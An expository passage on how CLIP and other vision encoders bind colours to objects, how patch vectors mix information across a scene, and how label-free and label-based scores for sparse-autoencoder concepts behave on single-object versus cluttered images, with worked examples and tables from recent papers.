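An image vector can contain every concept in a scene and still not show which ones belong together. Suppose the four entries of a vector stand for yellow, black, taxi and dog, and each object's vector is the sum of its concepts. A yellow taxi is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a black dog is (0, 1, 0, 1). A photograph of both gives

$$(1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)$$

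Suppose the four entries of a vector stand for yellow, black, taxi and dog. A yellow taxi is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a black dog is (0, 1, 0, 1), so a scene with both sums to (1, 1, 1, 1). A black taxi, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a yellow dog, (1, 0, 0, 1), have the same sum. No method could tell the two scenes apart from this vector, however many photographs it had. The sum loses the information about which color belongs to which object, which researchers call binding.

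In this example, the two scenes can be told apart by giving each object's vector a fifth entry, the product of its "yellow" and "taxi" entries. This entry is 1 for a yellow taxi and 0 for the other three objects, so the first scene becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the second (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Real vectors would need many such products, or some other way of marking which concepts belong to the same object.

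Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested how closely CLIP follows this additive pattern. Their account has two levels, in which a scene vector is roughly the sum of its object vectors and each object vector is roughly the sum of its concept vectors:

$$f(x) \approx u_{o_1} + u_{o_2} \approx \sum_i u_{c_{1,i}} + \sum_i u_{c_{2,i}}$$

Averaging the image vectors of all scenes that contain a red lion, for example, gives an estimate of the vector for that object. On rendered scenes of two coloured animals, sums of object vectors accounted for 75% of the variation between scene vectors, while sums of concept vectors accounted for 30%. Using separate vectors for each position in the scene raised these figures to 84% and 71%. An untrained network reached 53% and 34% with positions included, so some of the additive structure comes from the images or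 the architecture rather than CLIP's training.

Object vectors can also be used to edit a scene vector, by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. For CLIP on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, the result matched the intended new scene every time. With object vectors taken from pictures of single objects, it matched 97% of the time. At least in these simple scenes, then, an object contributes much the same thing to the vector whether it appears alone or with other objects.

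Object vectors contain more than the sum of their concept vectors, and the remainder holds the binding information, meaning which concepts belong to the same object. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from the scene vectors, a classifier's accuracy at recognising individual concepts fell from 0.94 to 0.05, but its accuracy at recognising whole objects fell only from 0.96 to 0.85. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both almost to zero.

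CLIP doesn't seem to build this extra part by a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's vector from a list of its objects' concepts, then tested them on new combinations. The predicted vectors usually contained the right concepts, but for image encoders they identified the right objects at most 20% of the time. This suggests that CLIP learned many combinations separately, in which case a dictionary might need an entry for "yellow taxi" as well as entries for "yellow" and "taxi". Models that the researchers trained from scratch on artificial scenes did learn to bind unfamiliar combinations. Products of concept vectors, much like the fifth entry above, best described those models' scene vectors.

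Nearly all of this evidence comes from synthetic scenes with two objects. The additive pattern also held for scenes with three CLEVR objects and for realistic pictures made by an image generator, but these are still very different from COCO street scenes.

### Information that is present but hard to read

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, asked whether CLIP's image vector shows which colour belongs to which object. They generated 5,000 CLEVR scenes for each number of objects from two to ten, using three shapes and eight colours. For each shape, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the shape's colour from the image vector. They tested the probes on combinations of objects that did not occur in the training scenes.

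CLIP's image vectors clearly contain more than a list of colours and shapes. With two objects, the probes for the larger CLIP model were right 96% of the time. The paper gives chance as 12%, but a stricter and more informative baseline is about 56%, the score someone would get by guessing between the colours in the picture without knowing which object had which. An encoder that the researchers trained to recognise colours without linking them to objects reached 66%.

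As the number of objects rose, the probe's accuracy on image vectors fell gradually from about 0.9 to about 0.6. Part of this drop comes from the scoring: when a scene contained several cubes, the probe had to get all their colours right. With ten objects, there are about 3.3 of each shape, so a probe that independently got each colour right 86% of the time would pass only about 60% of the time. But accuracy on text vectors stayed above 0.8 under the same rule, so the scoring cannot explain why images did worse than captions. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that images are harder because objects in a picture overlap and the encoder has to disentangle them, while objects in a caption have separate words.

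A second experiment tested binding in much more crowded scenes. Every image contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contained one red sphere. Linear classifiers detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each number of objects and tested each one on only 100 images, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a vector that recorded only the colours and shapes present would hardly change when one red sphere was added.

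These results contradict the strongest reading of a proof by Kang and colleagues, who argue that scenes with swapped colours must get the same vector in an ideal version of CLIP's space. They assume that a colour shifts every object's vector in the same direction, as in the taxi and dog example. CLIP's actual vectors depart from this assumption enough for a probe to tell the swapped scenes apart. The proof also allows for random noise, in which case the swapped scenes' vectors have a cosine similarity close to 1. But a probe can still separate vectors that close if they always differ in the same way.

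This information is much harder to recover with CLIP's own text vectors. When Koishigarina and colleagues used CLIP to choose between a correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 58% of the time on CLEVR test scenes, where chance is 50%. They then trained a single matrix to transform the text vectors, without changing the image vectors, and accuracy rose to 95%. Concept methods that use CLIP's word vectors as concepts may therefore miss information that a trained probe would find in the same image vector.

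Combining text vectors by hand doesn't solve this. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports that separate text vectors for each object matched fine details almost perfectly. Merging them into one search vector made 998 of 1,000 searches worse on at least one attribute, including every search for a scene with six or more objects.

### Whether patches escape the problem

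Patch-level vectors avoid the final step in which the class token summarises the whole image. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps on 16,288 COCO photographs, each with one main and one secondary object from fixed lists, such as a cat or dog with a bench, chair, couch or bed. They made all the pairings equally common so that a probe could not predict "couch" from "cat". They then trained linear probes to identify each object from either the class token or the average of the patches that covered it.

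In BLIP, a model trained to caption images, the class token was nearly as good as the patches for the main object, with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.92. For the secondary object it was much worse, at 0.66 compared with 0.81. The results for the secondary object in the smaller CLIP model help to separate two kinds of loss:

| How the secondary object was identified in CLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text vectors compared with the image vector | 0.57 |
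| Probe trained on the class token | 0.65 |
| Probe trained on the object's own patches | 0.77 |

The first 8 points of improvement come from reading the same vector better, and the next 12 come from using the patches. But Khajuria and colleagues used COCO's outlines to choose these patches, so the last probe benefited from object locations that concept discovery doesn't have.

The larger CLIP model was an exception. In its later layers, the class token identified objects better than the objects' own patches did, so a single scene vector doesn't always lose more than patch vectors do. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2025), however, found that language models attached to CLIP's vision encoder succeed at visual tasks that CLIP fails, and used controlled experiments to trace part of this advantage to the models' use of patch vectors.

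Patches have a different problem because each one also contains information about the rest of the scene. BLIP's probes could identify both objects from patches covering only one of them 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight combinations. In a vision transformer trained only to classify images, the main object could be identified from a randomly chosen patch 84% of the time, compared with 88% from the class token. Some of those patches will have been on the object itself, but Khajuria and colleagues also found that one object could be identified almost as well from patches on the other. In concept discovery, a "cat" concept could therefore be active on the couch, and its mask could spread well beyond the cat. How far it spreads would depend on how strong the cat's trace is in the other patches, which a probe's accuracy doesn't measure.

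CLIP's convolutional version mixed objects somewhat less. The main object could be identified from patches on the secondary object 80% of the time, compared with 88% for a vision transformer. The secondary object could be identified from patches on the main one about equally often in both, at 59% and 60%. The choice of layer also matters, because in many of the networks secondary objects became harder to identify in the last few layers, which concept methods often use.

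Objects left out of captions were harder to identify, even from their own patches. For secondary objects in BLIP, probe accuracy fell by 17 points when the model's caption did not mention the object, whether the probe used the class token (0.96 to 0.79) or the object's patches (0.99 to 0.82). Such objects are probably smaller or partly hidden, so the captions may not be the cause of the drop.

Patches carry some information about which of them belong to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether two patches came from the same object. Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time. The best probes reached 82.9% accuracy for CLIP, 84.2% for a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, and 90.2% for DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels.

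The signal that two patches belong to the same object weakens with distance. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that, on COCO, a probe on DINOv3 gave neighbouring patches of the same object a 0.69 probability of belonging together, but only 0.44 when they were more than 15 patches apart. CLIP showed a similar decline. After matching for object size, the probe was also 10.5 points less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and the gap was 27.8 points for smaller objects. A concept such as "leg" can still be identified despite this confusion, because it doesn't matter whose leg it is. In a crowd, though, the patches may not show which person the red jacket belongs to.

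## Scoring concepts without human labels

No image collection has labels for everything that a sparse autoencoder's latents might respond to, so researchers also use scores that need no labels. Some compare the images that activate a latent, the regions where it is active, or the directions in the dictionary. Others test whether a language model can predict a latent's activity. Most published results come from single-object images, so we often have to infer from the scores' definitions how they would behave on a street scene.

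### Comparing whole images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the monosemanticity score. A monosemantic latent responds to a single concept, so the photographs that activate it should resemble one another. The score measures this in three steps:

1. Run *N* photographs through a separate image encoder, such as DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity *s<sub>nm</sub>* of every pair.
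2. Record the latent's strength on each photograph and rescale it to between 0 and 1, which gives *a<sub>n</sub>*.
3. Average the similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both photographs activate the latent strongly.

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula printed in Pach and colleagues' paper divides by the number of pairs, *N*(*N* − 1), instead of the total weight. They probably divided by the total weight in practice, because they report scores of 1.00, which the printed formula could give only if the latent were at full strength on every photograph.

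On ImageNet, the original channels in CLIP's last layer had an average score of 0.01, while the latents of a Matryoshka autoencoder averaged up to 0.23. The best latents in the largest dictionaries reached 1.00, but a latent that responded only to two near-identical photographs would also score 1.00. Pach and colleagues also showed crowd workers the top 16 photographs for each of two latents and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The workers agreed with the score about 79% of the time, but only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1. Because the question was partly about overall similarity, this agreement does not show that the score can pick out a small shared object.

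The score also depends on the encoder used for the comparison. With CLIP instead of DINOv2, the same original channels averaged 0.48. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) attribute this to CLIP's vectors all pointing in roughly similar directions. Pairs of photographs from their test collection had an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3. A monosemanticity score of 0.5 is therefore close to the baseline for CLIP but far above it for DINOv3.

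### One traffic light in many streets

Suppose a latent responds only to traffic lights, and the photographs that activate it show a taxi rank at noon, a wet junction at night and a crowded market street. Suppose also that each photograph's vector is the sum of eight perpendicular object vectors of equal length. If any two of the photographs share only the traffic light, their similarity is 1/8, or about 0.13, which is also the latent's monosemanticity score.

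A second latent responds to traffic lights in some photographs and parked bicycles in others, but all of its photographs come from the same crossing. If every two of them share six of their eight objects, this polysemantic latent scores 0.75, six times as high as the clean one. On close-ups of traffic lights, the clean latent would score 1. The score can therefore drop between simple and crowded images even when the latent responds to the same thing in both.

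Filus and Pokuciński avoid the external encoder by comparing which latents are active together. For each photograph, they list the latents that exceed their own average strength. They then take pairs of photographs that activate the latent being scored and divide the number of latents on both lists by the number on either list. The average over these pairs is the Tversky monosemanticity score. A latent that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food scored 0.05, compared with about 0.3 on the older score.

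This version depends even more directly on context. Filus and Pokuciński expect a "bird wings" latent to score well because beaks and feathers tend to appear with wings. The things that appear with traffic lights are less predictable. If two street photographs have 32 active latents each and share only the one for traffic lights, their overlap is 1/63, or 0.016. If they show the same crossing and share 24 latents, their overlap is 24/40, or 0.6. Filus and Pokuciński tested the score only on Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, with one vector per photograph.

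### Comparing only the active region

The semantic coherence score in *CBM-Bench* compares the parts of each photograph that the concept marks. It starts from a heatmap *A* of the concept and a DINOv2 vector *F<sub>p</sub>* for each position *p*, enlarged to the resolution of the photograph. The heatmap's positive values serve as weights:

$$v = \frac{\sum_p \max(A_p, 0)\, F_p}{\sum_p \max(A_p, 0)}$$

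The score is the average cosine similarity of these region vectors across the photographs in which the concept is active. Suppose 90% of the weight falls on the traffic light and 10% on its surroundings, which differ completely from one photograph to the next. The similarity is then

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.99$$

Scoring the active region raises the clean latent's score from 0.13 to 0.99. For the mixed latent, a traffic-light region and a bicycle region have a similarity of only about 0.01, even with identical surroundings. If its photographs divide evenly between the two objects, its score falls from 0.75 to about 0.5. The clean latent then correctly ranks above the mixed one.

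This advantage is lost if the heatmap covers the whole photograph, because the comparison is then between whole scenes again. Patch vectors also contain traces of other objects, so even a precise heatmap doesn't remove the context completely. A concept can also consistently mark the wrong thing. *CBM-Bench* suggests this may be happening in several models trained with concept labels, whose heatmaps seem to cover a whole object when the concept is one of its parts.

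The C² score, which *CFM* takes from earlier work, also uses DINOv2 to measure how consistently a concept marks similar things, without human annotations. On ImageNet, *CFM* scored 0.465, while two other methods that locate their concepts scored about 0.30. The score fell from 0.488 with about 4,000 latents to 0.418 with about 16,000. This is surprising because narrower concepts might be expected to mark more similar regions. These figures come from ImageNet, so they don't show whether the regions would stay consistent in crowded scenes.

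### Counting a concept's meanings

*CBM-Bench* uses two further scores to show whether a concept has two distinct meanings or a single loose one, which average similarity does not show. Both scores are based on the 15 images where the concept is strongest.

For concept polysemantic entropy (CPE), a vision-language model describes the marked region of each image in short phrases, and similar phrases are merged into groups. If a share *q<sub>i</sub>* of the descriptions falls into group *i* of *n*, the score is

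$$\mathrm{CPE} = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \log q_i$$

The score is 1 when the descriptions are spread evenly over the groups and lower when one group dominates. For a traffic light cut out of an image of a dark street, the model might output "red lamp", "signal" or "metal pole". Unless the merging step groups these phrases together, a concept with a single meaning will look polysemantic.

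The visual polysemanticity score (VPS) uses region vectors instead of words. For each concept, it divides the 15 vectors into two to six clusters and measures how well separated the clusters are with the silhouette score, which is high when vectors are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. A concept counts as polysemantic if its best silhouette score exceeds a threshold, and VPS is the percentage of polysemantic concepts in a model.

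Traffic lights by day and by night could form two clear clusters and count as polysemantic, although most people would call them one concept. Conversely, fifteen regions with nothing in common would be about equally far apart, so they would form no clear clusters and the concept would wrongly count as not polysemantic. A low VPS therefore means little unless the regions are also similar to one another.

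### Comparing dictionary directions

Some scores use no images at all. Dictionary coherence is the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two of the dictionary's directions:

$$\mathrm{Coherence} = \max_{k \neq l} |d_k \cdot d_l|$$

High coherence means that at least two latents are nearly redundant. With 12,288 latents there are about 75 million pairs, and one duplicate pair is enough to raise coherence to 1. *CBM-Bench* instead uses a dictionary disentanglement score, which is 1 minus the average similarity between directions, with negative similarities counted as zero. A few duplicates hardly affect this score.

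Neither score can be used to detect a latent that blends two things. If one latent stands for "taxi and road" and another for "dog and pavement", their directions can still be perpendicular, which gives the best possible value on both scores. The scores also stay the same whether the dictionary is applied to portraits or to street scenes. Clutter can affect them only indirectly, if training on crowded images changes the directions.

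### Predicting activity from captions

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a more direct test from research on language models. The autointerpretability score measures whether a short description of a latent is good enough to predict where it will be active:

1. Divide each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe the textures, shapes and colours in each cell.
2. For one latent, find the ten photographs with the highest average strength. Average the strengths within each cell and convert them to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
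3. Show a language model the captions and strengths for five of these photographs, and ask it to state in one sentence what activates the latent.
4. Give the model this sentence and the captions for the other five photographs and five random ones, and ask it to predict the strength in all 160 cells.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

The language model explained one latent in bird photographs as green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass. Its predictions of how strongly the latent would activate had a correlation of 0.76 with the true strengths. As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions in one set-up, and the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero. This shows that the captions carry information about what activates the latents.

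To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers had people do the same task for two latents, "branches" and "water", using the pictures instead of captions. After excluding vague answers, they had 16 participants. Across 14 images, the model's accuracy correlated with the participants' at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true agreement could be anywhere from very weak to strong. Because the images cover only two latents, the result is also weak evidence of whether the score ranks different latents as people would.

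This procedure would put small objects at a disadvantage. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell is 56 pixels wide and contains sixteen 14-pixel patches. If a traffic light fills two of those patches, averaging over the cell reduces its strength to an eighth, and the caption may describe only the building behind it. Choosing photographs by average strength also favours those where the concept covers a large area.

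Many small objects might not be tested. Chiaburu and colleagues dropped latents that were rarely active, then scored the 200 with the highest average strength across the collection. This favours common things that cover large areas, such as water and foliage, over small ones such as traffic lights. They also note that a fixed grid ignores the layout of the scene and that captions lose visual detail. A low score may therefore come from the captions or the language model rather than the latent.

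### Good reconstruction and low scores

Chiaburu and colleagues applied these scores to 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three autoencoder types, three encoders (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) and three datasets (CUB, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Caltech 101). They describe all three datasets as single-object. The autoencoder types were a standard one with ReLU, a TopK version, and a matching-pursuit version, which repeatedly picks the latent that best fits the part of the patch vector not yet reconstructed. The table gives each type's average over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the patch vectors that the autoencoder reproduces.

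| Type | Active latents per patch | Reconstruction | Coherence | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,100 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three types reconstruct the vectors well, but their autointerpretability is modest at best. Chiaburu and colleagues take this as evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee interpretable latents. But the ReLU and TopK versions are far less sparse than most of the autoencoders described earlier. They use thousands of latents to rebuild each vector of only 384 or 768 numbers, so their good reconstruction is unsurprising and their latents had little pressure to specialise. The only version that was sparse in the usual sense had the highest average autointerpretability.

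Across the 27 autoencoders, Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between monosemanticity and autointerpretability, or between either and any other score. Matching pursuit with DINOv2 on ImageNet had the highest autointerpretability score, 0.43, but a monosemanticity score of only 0.001.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the formula. Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed version of the monosemanticity score, which divides by the number of pairs. Under this formula, a latent that was active at full strength on 1% of the photographs would score 0.0001, even if those photographs were identical. The score therefore largely measures how often a latent is active, and in the table it falls as the autoencoders become sparser. This could also explain why Chiaburu and colleagues reported much lower scores than Pach and colleagues, and why DINOv2's original channels, which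 are active on nearly every photograph, scored slightly higher than the latents.

The coherence figures are also doubtful. The ReLU dictionaries had the same coherence to four decimal places on all three datasets, and ViT and SigLIP shared the same value, 0.2111. Dictionaries shaped by different data would be unlikely to agree so closely. For vectors with this many dimensions, 12,288 random directions would have a coherence of about 0.2, so the figure may only reflect the random directions from which training started. Other researchers have found that some label-free scores barely distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

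The correlations compare averages for whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether a language model can explain the latents with high monosemanticity better than the others within a single autoencoder.

### Which scores agree in CBM-Bench

*CBM-Bench* includes five models with discovered concepts. *CFM* and MSAE use Matryoshka autoencoders, DN-CBM uses an ordinary autoencoder, D-CBM clusters image segments, and SALF-CBM scores a list of concepts at each position. The main tests use CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, a dataset with outlined object parts. The researchers kept only the Pascal-Part images with one annotated object because a second object could influence the evidence for a concept and make the results harder to interpret. A study of clutter would need to measure that influence.

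On these datasets, VPS and dictionary disentanglement agreed, with both Matryoshka models doing best. They also tended to have the highest semantic coherence, but CPE ranked them among the most polysemantic. When 45 people judged 60 concepts, their ratings correlated with VPS at 0.51 and with CPE at 0.18. *CBM-Bench* calls both correlations statistically significant, but its p-values do not fit a sample of 60. With that many concepts, a correlation of 0.18 could easily arise by chance.

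Coherence also fell without added clutter. In the models trained with concept labels, it averaged 46–52% on CUB but only 34–40% on Pascal-Part, although both collections show one object per image. *CBM-Bench* attributes the difference to the small size of the parts. The variety of objects may also have contributed, since CUB contains only birds and Pascal-Part has 20 kinds of object.

An additional test used 5,000 multi-object images from COCO, without retraining the models:

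| Model | Concepts counted as polysemantic (VPS) | Semantic coherence |
|---|---|---|
| *CFM* | 33.1% | 0.267 |
| D-CBM | 38.1% | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39.5% | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM | 61.7% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65.2% | 0.160 |

The Matryoshka models again did well, so their advantage is not limited to single-object images. The D-CBM results show why VPS needs a second score. D-CBM had the second-lowest share of polysemantic concepts, but its regions were much less similar to one another than those of MSAE, which had nearly the same VPS. Many of D-CBM's concepts may be too diffuse to form clear clusters.

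MSAE has the highest coherence on COCO, though it starts from one vector per image rather than from patches as *CFM* does. A model can therefore score relatively high in crowded scenes without encoding patches. But the two models also use different encoders and heatmap methods. A broader heatmap includes more of the surroundings, so part of the gap in coherence could come from how the regions were drawn.

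## Scoring concepts against human labels in simple and complex images

Human labels give a score a fixed target, so it no longer depends on which encoder compares the photographs. Researchers can also apply the same score to simple and complex images, and have done so for four methods, using the outlines of parts in PartImageNet and of objects and materials in COCO-Stuff. In COCO-Stuff's everyday scenes, some concept fits each outline about as well as in PartImageNet. But the concept that fits a given label changes more often from scene to scene, and each concept spreads over more labels. Some of this difference comes from how people labelled the two collections.

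### Locality, consistency and impurity

*CFM* defines three scores based on each concept's activity. Two of them use a mask of the concept in each photograph, made up of the most active pixels that together hold 90% of the concept's total activity in that photograph. Because there is no fixed threshold, even a faint response produces a mask.

Locality averages the IoU of the best-fitting concept for each outline:

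$$\mathrm{Locality} = \operatorname*{mean}_{l}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x \text{ in } X_l}\ \max_{c}\ \mathrm{IoU}(c, l, x)$$

Here *X<sub>l</sub>* is the set of photographs that contain label *l*, and *c* stands for a concept. Consistency uses a single concept for all the photographs with a given label, so it averages over photographs before it picks the best concept:

$$\mathrm{Consistency} = \operatorname*{mean}_{l}\ \max_{c}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x \text{ in } X_{l,c}}\ \mathrm{IoU}(c, l, x)$$

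The set *X<sub>l,c</sub>* contains every photograph with the label or the concept, and a photograph with only one of them counts as zero.

Suppose three photographs each show a wheel, and each of three latents marks the wheel in a different photograph with an IoU of 0.6 and is inactive in the other two. Locality is 0.6 because every wheel has a latent that marks it with that IoU. Consistency is only 0.2 because each latent marks just one of the three wheels. If a single latent marked all three wheels with an IoU of 0.6, both scores would be 0.6. If that latent also responded to manhole covers in two photographs without wheels, locality would stay at 0.6 but consistency would fall to 0.36.

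Impurity measures how far a concept spreads over different labels within one photograph. If a share *p<sub>l</sub>* of its strength falls on label *l*, its impurity there is

$$-\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

The background counts as one more label. *CFM* averages this quantity over the photographs in which the concept is active, then over concepts. With natural logarithms, a concept that falls entirely on one label scores 0, a 90–10 split between two labels scores 0.33 and an even split scores 0.69, so lower is better. Low impurity doesn't rule out a polysemantic concept, because a latent that marked only wheels in some photographs and only dogs in others would also score 0.

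### The same scores on two collections

*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) compares its model, LG-CBM, with the results reported in *CFM* for CFM and two older methods. All except SALF-CBM use sparse autoencoders to learn their concepts from patches. The table gives locality and consistency as percentages.

| Score and collection | SALF-CBM | PatchSAE | *CFM* | LG-CBM |
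|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locality, PartImageNet | 16.4 | 32.2 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Locality, COCO-Stuff | 19.5 | 34.6 | 44.5 | 50.7 |
| Consistency, PartImageNet | 9.9 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 21.8 |
| Consistency, COCO-Stuff | 6.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 21.1 |
| Impurity, PartImageNet | 0.841 | 0.353 | 0.333 | 0.206 |
| Impurity, COCO-Stuff | 1.143 | 0.663 | 0.539 | 0.406 |

Locality is equal or higher on COCO-Stuff for all four methods, meaning that the best concept for an outline fits it at least as well in an everyday scene as on a single object. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that clutter degrades concepts.

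Consistency is lower on COCO-Stuff for all four, but by very different amounts. SALF-CBM's score falls by about a third, while PatchSAE's barely falls. LG-CBM's drop of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.8 across its three training runs, so it may be noise. With DINOv2 in place of CLIP, LG-CBM's drop is clearer, from 26.6 to 22.8.

Impurity changes most between PartImageNet and COCO-Stuff. On PartImageNet, LG-CBM's average impurity corresponds to a concept with 95% of its strength on one label and 5% on another. On COCO-Stuff, the split is 86–14. For CFM, the split goes from about 90–10 to 77–23.

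### How much of the gap comes from the labels

Impurity can rise a great deal without any change in the concept, because the two collections label the area around an object differently. In PartImageNet, everything outside the labelled parts is background, so a concept that covers road, trees and sky equally has an impurity of 0. COCO-Stuff has separate labels for these materials, so the same concept on the same photograph would score log 3, or about 1.10.

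The bias can also go the other way. In PartImageNet, a latent that covers a whole car is impure because it spreads over the tyres, the bodywork and the side mirror, whereas COCO-Stuff has one label for the car. The published averages don't show which effect is larger. This could be checked simply by merging all the labels in each COCO-Stuff scene except those of one object into "background" and calculating impurity again. If most of the gap disappeared, the labels would be the main cause.

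Locality has a different bias. Large regions, such as the sky and grass that often fill much of a scene, are easier to match on a coarse grid than small ones, such as a bird's foot. The equal scores could therefore hide a loss of precision on objects of the same size. Ruling this out would require comparing outlines of similar area.

Offering more candidates is also an easy way to raise locality. When *CFM* let 128 latents be active per patch instead of six, locality on PartImageNet rose from 39.9 to 50.2, but consistency fell from 16.0 to 13.1. An ordinary autoencoder with the older sparsity penalty scored 48.0 on locality, compared with 43.4 for the standard model in the same test, but only 2.8 on consistency. Hardly any latent fitted the same thing repeatedly, even though nearly every outline had a latent that happened to fit it.

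The settings affect even which dataset gets the higher locality score. *CFM* with 128 active latents per patch scored slightly lower on COCO-Stuff (48.9) than on PartImageNet (50.2), and so did LG-CBM with DINOv2 (48.4 and 49.3). Consistency and impurity, however, were worse on COCO-Stuff in every version of *CFM* tested, whatever the dictionary size, number of active latents or type of autoencoder. Since all these versions were scored against the same two sets of labels, the results don't show how much of the difference is due to the scenes and how much to the labels.

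The training images seem to matter less. *CFM* is normally trained on CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images. Retraining it on ImageNet, which includes the PartImageNet photographs, left the gap almost unchanged, with consistency at 15.4 on PartImageNet and 13.2 on COCO-Stuff. But neither version was trained on COCO, so training on everyday scenes might still help.

Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to about 16,000 raised *CFM*'s consistency on COCO-Stuff from 12.5 to 13.6, but consistency on PartImageNet showed no upward trend. This fits the idea that varied scenes need more concepts, though the larger dictionary closed only about a third of the gap.

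### Matching groups of latents to labels

Klotz and colleagues used one vector per photograph, so their latents have no location to compare with an outline. They instead compared the photographs in which a latent is active, meaning its strength is above zero, with those that have a given label.

They measured the match with the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct activations divided by the sum of all activations and all labelled photographs. A score of 1 means that the latent is active on exactly the labelled photographs. Because one label may be split between several latents, they also built groups:

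1. Find the latent that best matches the label.
2. Set aside the labelled photographs that it covers.
3. Find the latent that best matches the labelled photographs still left.
4. Combine the latents with a logical OR, so that the group is active whenever any of its members is.
5. Repeat until the F1 score stops improving or the group reaches its size limit, normally three.

Suppose "dog" holds in 20 photographs. Latent A is active in 12, of which 10 show a dog, so its F1 score is

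$$\frac{2 \times 10}{12 + 20} = 0.625$$

Latent B is active in nine other photographs, of which eight show a dog. Together the two latents are active in 21 photographs and correct in 18, which gives

$$\frac{2 \times 18}{21 + 20} \approx 0.88$$

Perhaps latent A responds to dogs on grass and latent B to dogs indoors. Neither is a good "dog" concept alone, but together they detect most of the dogs. Adding a latent can detect dogs that the others missed, but it can never remove their false positives. This is why Klotz and colleagues generally got the best matches by favouring precision when they chose each latent.

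Allowing groups of latents makes the test easier to pass, but three latents are harder for a person to understand than one. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group, half of CUB's 312 attributes needed no more than five, and very few needed more than ten. They suggest that an autoencoder hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs so many.

A large dictionary also produces good matches by chance because it has more latents to choose from, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

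After this correction, the autoencoders matched the labels better on COCO than on CUB, although COCO's crowded scenes should have scored lower than CUB's bird portraits if clutter always made concepts worse. Klotz and colleagues attribute the result to the labels. COCO has only 80, for broad, clearly different things such as "giraffe" and "umbrella", while many of CUB's 312 attributes differ only in a colour or a body part.

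The examples support this explanation. For the attribute "orange upperparts", three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched group showed birds with orange underparts. The latents had captured the colour but not its place on the bird. For "purple underparts", which is rare in CUB, none of the top four photographs showed the attribute. A test of clutter would need labels of similar difficulty in both collections, which could mean using more specific labels in COCO, such as "striped umbrella", or broader ones in CUB, such as "duck".

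### Changing one thing in a photograph

A latent can match a label without responding to the labelled object. In one of the COCO autoencoders, a latent matched "sports ball", but the four photographs that activated it most strongly all showed tennis scenes, and one of them had no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the latent responded to tennis in general rather than to the ball specifically.

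To detect such cases, they used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect. In synCUB, the generator changes one attribute of a bird, such as by replacing a solid breast with a spotted one, and keeps the rest of the bird, its pose and the background the same. In synCOCO, it removes every instance of one kind of object from a scene. They did not insert objects, because some additions, such as a car in a dining room, would look unrealistic.

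The perturbation score measures whether the matched group switches on or off as it should. For a group of latents, let the response be +1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if it switches it off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ<sub>add</sub> for the groups of the added attributes and Δ<sub>rem</sub> for those of the removed ones. The score is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

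Suppose 100 edits replace a solid breast with a spotted one. The "spotted" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 10, so Δ<sub>add</sub> is 0.5. The "solid" group switches off in 40 and on in 10, so Δ<sub>rem</sub> is −0.3. The score is 0.8. Because synCOCO has only removals, Δ<sub>add</sub> is set to zero and the highest possible score is 1 instead of 2, so scores on the two collections can't be compared directly.

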